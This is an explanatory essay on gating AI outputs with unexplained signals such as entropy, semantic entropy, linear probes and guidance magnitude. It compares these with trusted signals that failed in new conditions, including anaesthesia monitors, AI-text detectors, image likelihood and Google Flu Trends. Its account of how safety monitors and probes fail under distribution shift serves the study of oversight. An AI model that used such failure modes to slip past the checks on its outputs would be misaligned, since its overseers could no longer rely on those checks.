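# When it is safe to rely on an unexplained signal of output quality or safety

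## What these signals are and what it means to gate outputs with them

A *signal* is a number computed from an AI model or its output that correlates with whether the output is good or safe. Models that generate text or images compute many numbers as they work, and researchers have found that simple summaries of these numbers correlate with the quality of the output. For example, a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities tend to be more spread out when the answer is wrong. Signals are appealing because they are available as soon as the answer is, whereas an expert may need an hour to check whether the answer is right.

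A *gate* is a rule that compares a signal with a fixed value, the *threshold*, and then releases the output, blocks it or sends it elsewhere, perhaps to a person or a stronger model. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers question x when its risk score r(x) ≤ τ, where τ is the threshold, and abstains otherwise. They choose τ on a *calibration set*, a batch of labelled examples kept apart from the training data, and take the largest value at which the error rate among answered questions stays within a stated limit.

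Such gates are in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes, a kind of signal described below, into user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch misuse.

### Whether, how strongly, and why

Anyone who proposes a signal should answer three questions: whether it correlates with output quality or safety, how strong the correlation is, and why it holds. Data can answer the first two. For example, *REWIND* (2026), which presents a method for repairing faulty chains of reasoning, collected repeated answers to 500 competition mathematics problems and measured the average entropy of each answer (entropy, defined below, measures how spread out the probabilities are). The correlation exists in this data, since wrong answers had higher average entropy than right ones on 88% of the questions where the two could be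 compared.

The reported *AUROC* for entropy is 0.746. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Here, the wrong answer has higher entropy than the correct one about three times in four, but this result doesn't explain why.

A signal is *unexplained* when people know that it correlates with output quality or safety, and how strongly, but not why. Nobody can then tell in advance when the correlation will stop. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) make this complaint about detectors for copied images in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, arguing that success in past tests does not establish that the detectors stay reliable in other settings.

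A signal's strength can also vary between models. Phillips and colleagues computed semantic entropy for four small language models on the same trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.884 for one model and 0.752 for another. Someone who knew why the signal worked might have predicted that gap, but without an explanation, the only way to find out how well it works on a fifth model is to measure it.

### Token entropy and semantic entropy

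Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With p(v) as the probability of token v, and the sum running over the whole vocabulary,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

If four tokens share the probability equally, H is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one token has 97% and three others have 1% each, H is 0.17. Low entropy means that the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. To score a whole answer, people usually average H over its tokens.

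The usual explanation for why this tracks quality is that a model with no firm basis for an answer spreads probability across many options. That is plausible, but researchers disagree about where in the answer the information is. In the *REWIND* data, the plain average did better than the highest single value (0.746 against 0.677). *EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the averages for right and wrong mathematical answers largely overlap, but that wrong answers are less stable, with 1.7 to 3.6 times as many sudden rises in entropy. For factual questions answered from memory, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that the entropy of the first answer token predicts correctness nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, and much better than the entropy of the second or third token. These findings may all hold for the tasks studied, but an engineer who averages entropy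 over a long medical answer cannot tell from them which of these effects, if any, the average picks up.

Token entropy also has a known defect. A model may be sure of a fact and unsure only of how to phrase it, and the spread over phrasings raises the entropy all the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a signal to get round this. They put the same question to the model several times (ten, in their experiments), used another language model to group the answers that mean the same thing, and computed entropy over the groups. With P(c) as the probability of meaning c,

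SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c).

In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose seven out of ten samples gave the first answer and three gave the second. Treating these proportions as probabilities gives a semantic entropy of 0.61. If all ten had given the same answer, even in different words, the entropy would be zero. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

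Semantic entropy is the best understood of these signals. An answer that changes with the random seed has little basis, and Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to catch such arbitrary errors. They acknowledge that it misses errors the model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. Phillips and colleagues saw this in one Qwen model, where many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate them.

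Nobody trains a model to make the spread of its answers match its chance of being right, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an argument for why the two should match. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would improve the model's score on its training objective, and ordinary pre-training should already have made such an easy improvement. The paper proves that confidence matches accuracy exactly when no such easy improvements remain. The other steps of the argument are supported by proofs of weaker claims and by experiments that came out as the argument predicts.

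The argument covers base models, which have had only pre-training, when they answer directly. Instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning broke the match, and so did letting the model reason at length before answering. Commercial assistants have commonly been tuned this way and often reason before they answer. Sampling their answers may still rank right ones above wrong ones, which is enough for gating, but this argument gives no reason to expect that.

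### Confidence as mean token probability

Confidence, in its simplest form, is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it actually wrote. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

High confidence means the model wrote mostly tokens to which it assigned high probability. Confidence in this form depends only on the tokens the model chose, unlike entropy, which depends on all the alternatives.

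Token probabilities can be combined in many ways, and the choice matters. A common method averages their logarithms, which amounts to taking a geometric mean. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43, because the one unlikely token lowers the geometric mean more. Most of these formulas are motivated by empirical results rather than theory. Farquhar and colleagues, who use the logarithmic average themselves, say it has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification in the literature. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), which presents a method for judging the quality of reasoning, averages over only the least likely tokens and calls its formula "empirically rather than theoretically motivated".

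Part of the reason is that base models tend to give next tokens roughly the right probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a single letter is the whole answer, so the model's confidence in that letter is roughly the chance that the answer is correct. In a long answer, most tokens reflect choices of wording, and how their average confidence relates to the truth of the conclusion is unknown.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, gated outputs with a related signal called token confidence. It is the negative average log-probability of the few most likely tokens at each position, and it is high when one token dominates. They had models attempt each problem hundreds of times, kept only the attempts with high confidence, and chose the answer by a vote among those. For one model, keeping the tenth of attempts with the highest confidence near the end raised accuracy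 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 97.0% under a plain majority vote to 99.9%, but lowered it on another competition, HMMT 2025, from 92.9% to 88.9%. A user could not have told from the signal's definition which result to expect.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, later examined another of their scores, the lowest confidence over any long stretch of an attempt. In one small reasoning model, the score mostly measured how long the attempt was. We don't know whether that holds for larger models, but it shows that a signal can correlate fairly well with correctness for a reason its users never considered.

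### Linear probe scores

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and transforms that list layer by layer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on those activations to predict a property such as correctness or harmfulness. The simplest kind is linear. Take the activations x₁ to xₙ at one layer for the n tokens of a text, and a list of weights w of the same length as each activation. As Kramár and colleagues write it, the score is

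s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n.

Each product w·x is a weighted sum of the activations, so s measures how far the text lies, on average, along one direction in activation space. A standard function maps s plus a constant to a value between 0 and 1, which the gate compares with its threshold. Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights until the scores of good and bad examples differ as much as possible.

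Training selects a probe's weights for how well they predict a label, so a probe can work even if nobody had a hypothesis about why it should. Its success shows that the activations contain information related to the label, but not what that information is. When the label is whether an answer is correct, an obvious candidate is the question's difficulty, since models get hard questions wrong more often. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations can forecast correctness before the answer appears. A probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.683, while a baseline using the model's output probabilities and six features of the question, without activations, reached 0.681. Adding the activations to that baseline still raised the AUROC by about 0.05, so difficulty may not explain all of the probe's performance, and the study makes no claim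 about how much it explains.

Another test is to push the model's activations along the probe's direction, which should correct some wrong answers if the probe has found what makes the model err. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried this on seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, at six strengths each, and no wrong answer became right. They offer two explanations and cannot decide between them: the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or a push at a single layer and position may be too crude. In the five larger models, plain confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probe did, but a probe can give its score before the model has written anything.

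### Guidance magnitude

Image generators of the diffusion type begin with random noise and remove it in steps. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once without, and then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Engineers call this classifier-free guidance. The size of the difference is the guidance magnitude. With ε for the predicted noise and xₜ for the half-finished picture at step t, averaged over T steps,

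d = (1/T) Σ ‖ε(xₜ, prompt) − ε(xₜ, no prompt)‖.

The double bars stand for the length of the difference, treated as a single vector. A large d means that the prompt strongly influences the picture.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that d is unusually large when a model is about to reproduce an image from its training data, which can expose private or copyrighted material. They compared 500 prompts known to trigger copying in an early version of Stable Diffusion with 2,000 others. Measured at the first step of a single generation, d had an AUROC of 0.960, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts caught 76% of the copying ones. They reasoned informally that the text must be steering generation strongly, because a memorised prompt gives the same picture whatever the starting noise. Others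 have since used related measures for different purposes. For example, Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, use a "demand" score for video models, which is a ratio of two such differences.

More than a year after that observation, Kim and colleagues explained it mathematically. If training has fitted a prompt and its image very closely, the prediction with the prompt lands on that image at the first step, while the prediction without it stays near the average of all training images. The distance between the two predictions is then large whenever the memorised image is far from the average. This explanation assumes idealised predictions, the best possible given the data. Measurements from later steps need caution, because the two predictions can draw close together there without any copying.

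Memorisation is therefore a case where an unexplained signal became largely explained, but the explanation does not carry over to other uses of the same number. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) write in *Guidance as Variance Matching* that why guidance improves pictures in general "remains poorly understood". They propose that it restores variety which the model's averaged predictions lack. In one of their experiments, the difference between the two predictions consisted almost entirely of information about the requested content while the picture was still very noisy, but at low noise it was smaller than the model's own error. A magnitude averaged over all steps mixes these two cases, so anyone who proposed d as a sign of good or safe pictures would again be relying on an unexplained signal.

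### What a gate does to a day's answers

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. An assistant answers 10,000 medical questions a day and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Its operator adds an entropy gate, which flags 80% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. The gate therefore flags 800 wrong answers and 1,440 right ones, or 2,240 in total. It releases the other 7,760, of which 200 are wrong.

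| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all outputs that are bad before any gate | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) |
| Detection rate | Share of bad outputs that the gate flags | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| False-positive rate | Share of good outputs that the gate wrongly flags | 1,440 of 9,000 (16%) |
| Coverage | Share of outputs that the gate releases | 7,760 of 10,000 (77.6%) |
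| Selective risk | Share of released outputs that are bad | 200 of 7,760 (2.6%) |

The gate cuts the error rate among the answers that patients see from 10% to 2.6%. To do this, it holds up more than a fifth of all answers, and nearly two thirds of those are correct.

The table omits AUROC because it measures a signal across every possible threshold, while a gate uses only one. Moving the threshold to catch more wrong answers also flags more right ones, and AUROC summarises how good this trade-off is. Treating the gate's yes-or-no flag as the score, and counting ties as half, gives an AUROC of 0.82. That is slightly above the average that Farquhar and colleagues found for semantic entropy, so the invented gate is comparable to a real signal by this measure.

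All these figures describe the conditions in which the operator measured them. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those conditions and the gate's current ones, and it can do harm in two ways. First, the mix of questions may change while the signal behaves as before. If harder questions double the base rate of errors to 20%, and the gate still catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of correct answers, it releases 7,120 answers, of which 400 are wrong. Selective risk rises to 5.6%.

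The signal itself may also weaken. Suppose the base rate stays at 10%, but patients begin to ask about a treatment that the training data consistently got wrong. Many wrong answers now come with low entropy, and the detection rate falls to 40%. The gate then releases 600 wrong answers a day instead of 200, and selective risk is 7.4%. Meanwhile, flagged answers drop from 2,240 to 1,840, which looks like an improvement to an operator who watches only the flags and has nobody checking the released answers.

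## Past cases of trusted signals that failed in new conditions

In the invented clinic, the operator saw fewer flags while more wrong answers got through. Real signals have failed in much the same way, some after years of trust. Four well-documented cases involve anaesthesia monitors, detectors of machine-written text, image models and a flu tracker. The polygraph and a group of heart-rhythm drugs come up later, where they are relevant to other questions.

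### Anaesthesia monitors

Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) report in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* that anaesthetists use muscle relaxants in 62% of general anaesthetics. These drugs leave patients unable to move or speak, so a patient whose anaesthetic is too weak may be awake with no way of showing it. About one patient in 900 later remembers part of the operation.

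The Bispectral Index (BIS) monitor came on the market in 1994 as a way to detect awareness during anaesthesia. Electrodes on the forehead pick up the brain's electrical activity (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), and the monitor turns it into a number from 0 (flat EEG) to 100 (fully awake). Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60, so 60 serves as a threshold. The manufacturer has never published the complete formula, and *Advances in anesthesia technology are improving patient care, but many challenges remain* (Doyle, Dahaba and LeManach, 2018) calls the device a "black box".

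Researchers have since reconstructed much of the formula, which Schuller and Ly (2025), in *Counting the waves*, explain step by step. The monitor splits the EEG into frequencies and compares the power in different bands. One of the main ingredients is

Beta Ratio = log(power at 30–47 Hz ÷ power at 11–20 Hz),

which falls as an anaesthetic takes effect. The monitor blends this with a second ratio, which compares 40–47 Hz with the whole spectrum and gets more weight when slow waves are strong. Once the EEG is flat more than half the time, the formula drops the ratios altogether, and BIS is 50 minus half the percentage of flat time. The designers chose the blend that best fitted the drugs and patients in their development data. They did not derive it from any model of the brain or of consciousness, so BIS is an unexplained signal.

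To calibrate the scale, researchers gave people anaesthetic drugs and compared the index with their responses to a voice. The index fell as people stopped responding, but the values for responsive and unresponsive people overlapped a lot. Some people no longer responded at 75 while others still did at 51, and about 15% of participants responded at values between 50 and 60. These studies typically left out muscle relaxants, which would have paralysed the volunteers and prevented them from answering.

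The omission mattered because forehead electrodes also pick up activity from the forehead's muscles. In an awake person, muscle produces more than 90% of the signal power above 30 Hz, the range containing the Beta Ratio's upper band. Anaesthetics relax muscles as well as removing consciousness, so muscle activity and consciousness declined together in the calibration studies. A muscle relaxant removes muscle activity without affecting consciousness.

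In 2003, Messner and colleagues showed the effect in three members of their own team, who took a muscle relaxant while fully awake. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, a blog post on these experiments, reports that BIS fell from 96 or 97 to lowest values between 9 and 64, and recovered as the drug wore off. In 2015, Peter Schuller and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten volunteers with newer monitors. A tourniquet kept the drug out of one arm so the volunteers could still signal with that hand. BIS typically fell less, to a median of 66 with one relaxant and 73 with another, but it went as low as 44 and stayed below 60 for several minutes in some volunteers.

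The same group then played the volunteers' recordings to two rival monitors. *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2023) reports that the monitor's State Entropy index fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. The group played each recording 30 times, and the monitor did not always give the same values. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) reports that the index of consciousness fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials, and the index of response to pain in 11. All three studies rely on the same ten volunteers, so the replays add evidence about other monitors but not about other people.

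Halder and colleagues' study of six other volunteers shows most clearly how validation had gone wrong. The researchers recorded each person awake, awake but paralysed, and both sedated and paralysed. They then trained classifiers in the usual way, on the ordinary awake state and the sedated one. Several EEG measures separated those two states almost perfectly. One was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects how hard a recording is to compress. But the same classifier labelled every segment from the awake, paralysed volunteers as unaware. Average complexity was 0.84 in ordinary wakefulness, 0.62 in awake paralysis and 0.55 under sedation, so most of the apparent effect of losing consciousness came from losing muscle activity.

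Whether BIS uses muscle activity by design is in dispute. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* argues that the reconstructed formula does not appear to do so deliberately, and notes that relaxants barely change BIS in patients who are already anaesthetised. But a ratio that includes 30–47 Hz picks up muscle activity whether or not its designers intended it to, and anaesthetised patients have little muscle activity for relaxants to remove. In *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019) fitted a decision tree to recordings from 5,427 patients. Muscle power was one of the two measurements the tree used to separate BIS values above 61 from those below. The tree imitates the monitor's output and may not match its formula, but the result is consistent with the volunteer studies.

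The monitors did better in clinical trials than in these experiments. Pandit and Nimmo summarise the main trials in *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*. In the B-Aware trial, which gave relaxants to 2,463 patients at high risk of awareness, two patients in the BIS group were aware during surgery, compared with 11 under routine care. Two later trials compared BIS with an alarm on the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath and found no difference. Cochrane's *Bispectral index (BIS) for improving intraoperative awareness and early postoperative recovery*, a 2019 review of 52 studies, reached a similar result. Awareness affected three patients per 1,000 with BIS and nine per 1,000 when anaesthetists went by clinical signs such as blood pressure. When BIS was compared with gas monitoring, awareness affected one patient per 1,000 in both groups. The reviewers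 rated all of this evidence as low certainty, partly because awareness is rare.

BIS is probably better than relying on clinical signs, but nobody has shown that it is better than a gas alarm. A gas alarm is no use when the anaesthetic is given through a vein, which may be why guidance on the website of SIVA, the British society for intravenous anaesthesia, recommends an EEG monitor when such patients also receive a muscle relaxant. The volunteer studies found the monitors least reliable in a similar situation. Schuller and Ly would keep the monitors as an extra alarm on top of normal doses, but they would not give less anaesthetic because of a low reading. They point out that one B-Aware patient had full recall of surgery although BIS never rose above 55.

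An engineer who knew the formula and knew where high frequencies come from could have predicted the failure without any theory of consciousness. But the formula was secret, and users had to discover each of the monitor's weaknesses by experience, as Wang, Song and Wang (2026) observe in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. The muscle explanation also predicts that measures confined to frequencies where muscle contributes little should keep working during paralysis. Alpha-band power (8–13 Hz) fits this prediction. It misclassified only 7% of segments from awake, paralysed volunteers, although with six volunteers the true figure could be far higher. But a partial explanation can also mislead. Halder and colleagues had earlier built their own marker on slow frequencies to avoid muscle interference, and paralysis disturbed it too.

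### Perplexity as a sign of machine-written text

Language models write mostly by picking tokens to which they assign high probability. When a similar model scores the resulting text, most tokens again get high probability, whereas people's writing contains more surprises. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

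Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities, so the three-token answer from the earlier confidence example has a perplexity of 2.3.

Early tests of tools for detecting machine-written text were encouraging. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) coloured each word according to how highly a language model ranked it, and readers who used it correctly identified 72% of texts, up from 54% without it. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared the probability of a passage with that of slightly reworded copies, and reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles written by one model. The human writing in DetectGPT's main tests came from news stories, Wikipedia and online fiction, so most of the writers were fluent.

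After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, teachers began running students' essays through detectors, many of which relied at least partly on perplexity. The detectors were now judging many people who wrote in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

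The writers of the TOEFL and American essays differed in age and task, and the TOEFL sample was small, with 91 essays from one Chinese forum. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of changing the wording of the same essays. The detectors' false-positive rate on the TOEFL essays fell to about 12% after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, even though this made them partly machine-written. The rate on the American essays rose to about 57% after ChatGPT simplified them.

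Later work suggests the bias is avoidable, at least when developers know who will be writing. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, built detectors on essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, using perplexity and other language features. They found near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, divided a text's log-perplexity by a measure of how surprising another model's predictions would be on the same text. Their detector did equally well on non-native writers' essays before and after grammar correction.

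Other changes in conditions still cause errors in detectors of machine-written text. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy. By the company's own figures, it had caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. In *RAID* (2024), Dugan, Hwang and colleagues tested detectors on the output of 11 models and found that simple changes to how a model selects words, such as adding a penalty for repetition, could make them fail.

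When predictable wording failed as a signal of AI-written text, people already knew that it had worked because models choose probable words. But detection also depends on human writers choosing less probable words, which someone with a small vocabulary cannot do. One could predict from the same reasoning that a detector would flag famous passages such as the US Constitution, which models have seen many times in training, an example Hans and colleagues discuss. One could also predict the effect of a repetition penalty, which forces the model towards less probable words. Considering who else writes predictably would have been enough to suggest testing detectors on TOEFL essays, though not to predict how high the false-positive rate would be.

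### Likelihood as a sign of a familiar image

Some generative models assign a probability density, or likelihood, to every possible image. Training raises the likelihood of the training images, so it seems natural to treat a low-likelihood image as unfamiliar. Christopher Bishop proposed this kind of check in 1994 and illustrated it with measurements from oil pipelines. A system could use the check to refuse to classify inputs unlike its training data.

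For photographs, researchers had mostly assumed the correlation and seldom measured it. The standard validation used new images from the same collection, and the models did well. The model Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), needed 3.39 bits per colour value to encode its training images and 3.46 for new ones. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the new images were nearly as likely as the training images.

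In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) took a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. The house numbers needed only 2.39 bits per colour value, compared with about 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the model rated the average house number about 3,300 bits more likely than the average new CIFAR-10 photograph. A filter that accepted the most likely images would have favoured the house numbers. The researchers found the same reversal for other pairs of datasets and other types of model. But when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, likelihood worked as expected, so someone who had tried only that direction would have concluded that the signal was sound.

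Their own explanation is a short piece of mathematics. Suppose that two image collections have roughly the same average image x₀, and write Σ for the covariance of each collection, meaning how its pixel values vary and vary together. For a smooth log-density,

average log p(new) − average log p(training) ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σnew − Σtraining)],

where ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the simplified model that they analysed, the second derivatives that matter are negative. If the new images vary less than the training images, the bracket is negative as well, and the whole expression comes out positive. House numbers have about the same average colour as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they score higher. The formula also predicts that fading any image towards grey will raise its likelihood, and the researchers confirmed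 this.

Later papers have offered several other explanations. One is that, in many dimensions, the points of highest density can be very different from typical samples. In a bell-shaped distribution over 3,072 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units away because there is so little volume near the centre. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed the background of the image, which dominates the likelihood although it contains little information about the subject. They divided the likelihood by the likelihood under a second model that captures only background. For a model trained on pictures of clothes and tested on handwritten digits, this raised the AUROC from 0.089, far worse than guessing, to 0.994. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020),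 in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is, and used ordinary image compression to correct for this.

These accounts do not all agree. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the failure comes from the models' imperfect fit, not from the geometry. But Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that even a perfect model would not solve the problem, because re-encoding the images without losing any information can change which ones have high density.

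The geometry of high-dimensional distributions was in textbooks long before 2019, and it was reason enough to doubt that high likelihood means an input is familiar. But nobody could have predicted from the geometry alone that a model trained on images of animals and vehicles would assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to images of animals and vehicles. That result depended on the particular datasets, and running the test was easier than working it out in advance.

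### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate how much flu there was in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. The official figures came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which counts the share of visits to doctors that involve flu-like illness, and they arrived one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, described the method. They took 50 million common searches, tested how well each one followed the CDC's figures in nine regions, and kept the best 45. Their formula relates the share of doctor visits, I, to the combined share of those searches, Q:

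log(I ÷ (1 − I)) = β₀ + β₁ log(Q ÷ (1 − Q)).

The team fitted the formula to data up to early 2007 and tested it on the weeks from then until May 2008, when its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. But the team had chosen 45 searches out of 50 million to match 1,152 data points, so some searches would match by chance or because they were seasonal. The team had noticed this risk because searches for high-school basketball also follow the flu season.

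In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, spread outside the normal season, and Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches, underestimated it. Google revised the formula that autumn, but later estimates were too high. Around Christmas 2012 they were about double the CDC's figure, and *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that they had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's out-of-date reports had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches still contained useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

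Lazer and colleagues called the original formula "part flu detector, part winter detector", which accounts for the miss in 2009. They suspected that the overestimates came from Google's own changes to its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have produced more flu searches without any more flu. Alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13, which others had blamed, cannot explain more than two years of high estimates. Their explanation for the overestimates remains an inference, because Google never published the 45 searches and outsiders could not rerun the formula.

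People search for flu when they are ill, but also when they are worried, see news about it, or are shown a search suggestion. Someone who knew this could have predicted that new suggestions would push Google's flu estimates up, and could have asked the company's engineers to report such changes. But nobody could have predicted from these causes alone when Google would change its product or how far off the estimates would then be.

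### What the four cases share and where they differ

In all four cases, two things that occurred together in the validation data later occurred separately. In that data, conscious patients had muscle activity, human authors used a wide vocabulary, new images from the same collection were about as complex as the old ones, and flu came in winter. More data of the same kind would only have made people more confident. The failures were found when someone looked at a combination that the earlier tests had left out, such as an awake person with slack muscles or an honest writer with a small vocabulary. Nobody could have detected the failures from the readings alone, because a BIS of 50 looks the same whether the patient is unconscious or awake and paralysed.

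The cases differ in how quickly people could discover that the signal had failed. The CDC released figures every week, so anyone could measure the errors of Flu Trends, yet it overestimated flu for more than two years before Lazer and colleagues published their count. By contrast, a patient who was awake during surgery may not remember it, and a student whom a detector accuses usually has no proof of innocence, so the teacher may never learn that the flag was wrong. Failures of language-model gates will often be hard to discover too, because expert checks are slow.

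The cases also differ in how much an explanation would have helped. It would have helped most with the monitors, where the cause was physical and simple but the formula was secret. The explanation for perplexity was public, but its implications still needed testing. Researchers still disagree about why image likelihood failed, yet several have built corrections that work on the known failures. Flu Trends' overestimates probably came from product decisions inside Google, which an explanation of how sick people behave would not have included.

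The signals kept some value despite these failures. Flu searches improved a forecast that also used official data, and perplexity worked on GRE essays once developers had calibrated it for the people who write them. BIS still has some support from trials, though mainly in comparisons with weak alternatives. Raw likelihood performed worst, since in the pairs of collections where it failed, a gate would have done better with the signal reversed.

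## Whether a good track record is enough without an explanation

The BIS monitor, the text detectors and Google Flu Trends all had good records before they failed. Someone who must approve a gate today usually has the same kind of evidence, a signal that did well in tests for reasons nobody knows. People argued about whether that is enough long before language models existed. Psychologists argued about lie detectors, doctors about drugs, and philosophers about when a belief is justified.

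### The argument from untested conditions

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), from the US National Research Council, presents the clearest case against relying on a track record alone. A polygraph records bodily changes, such as in heart rate, while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The council's committee reviewed the science behind the test, paying particular attention to its use in screening government employees.

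In the 57 studies the committee used to measure accuracy, polygraph tests told lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". But the people in these studies lied about one specific incident, typically a mock crime, while screening uses general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information. The committee concluded that applying the results to screening was not justified. This objection is separate from the problem of false alarms, which the committee illustrated with an imaginary workforce of 10,000.

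The same reasoning applies to any signal and has four premises:

1. Validation covers only the conditions that the testers sampled.
2. Use will include other conditions.
3. Anyone who carries the result over assumes that the link between signal and quality stays the same in those other conditions.
4. Only knowledge of what the link depends on can support that assumption.

If all four are true, even an excellent record cannot by itself justify relying on a signal in conditions that nobody has tested.

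The first premise is easy to forget because statistics can establish so much about the sampled conditions. If an operator tests a gate on 1,000 randomly drawn wrong answers, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the measured detection rate will be more than five percentage points from the true rate below 1.4%. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the signal works. But Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, stress that such guarantees hold only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the test cases. The committee made the same point about mock crimes. An experiment with volunteers shows that the polygraph works for similar people in similar situations. It doesn't show whether a real crime would produce the same responses or whether a coached liar would pass. Researchers can test some of these possibilities, but they can't test every kind of person.

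Whether the second premise is true depends on the use. It was certainly true for polygraph screening, because the test is meant to catch spies and terrorists, and researchers can't recruit them for a trial. It is nearly as certain for an assistant that answers whatever people type. But a gate on a tool that reads one kind of form from one supplier may only ever run under the conditions its operator tested, and then the argument doesn't apply.

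Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, defends the third premise. Using the success rate on test data to estimate future errors assumes that the data will not change significantly, which the data cannot establish. Infinitely many models fit any finite set of observations, and their predictions for the next one differ. Physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before they found conditions in which the laws fail. Scorzato concludes that statistics alone cannot establish reliability, because every estimate of error rests on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

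That conclusion is also true of well-explained theories, as Scorzato accepts. But a physical theory usually has few assumptions, and they concern things people can measure, so a physicist can state where the theory should apply and decline to make predictions elsewhere. Nobody can do this for a neural network without knowing which features it uses, and an unexplained signal has the same problem.

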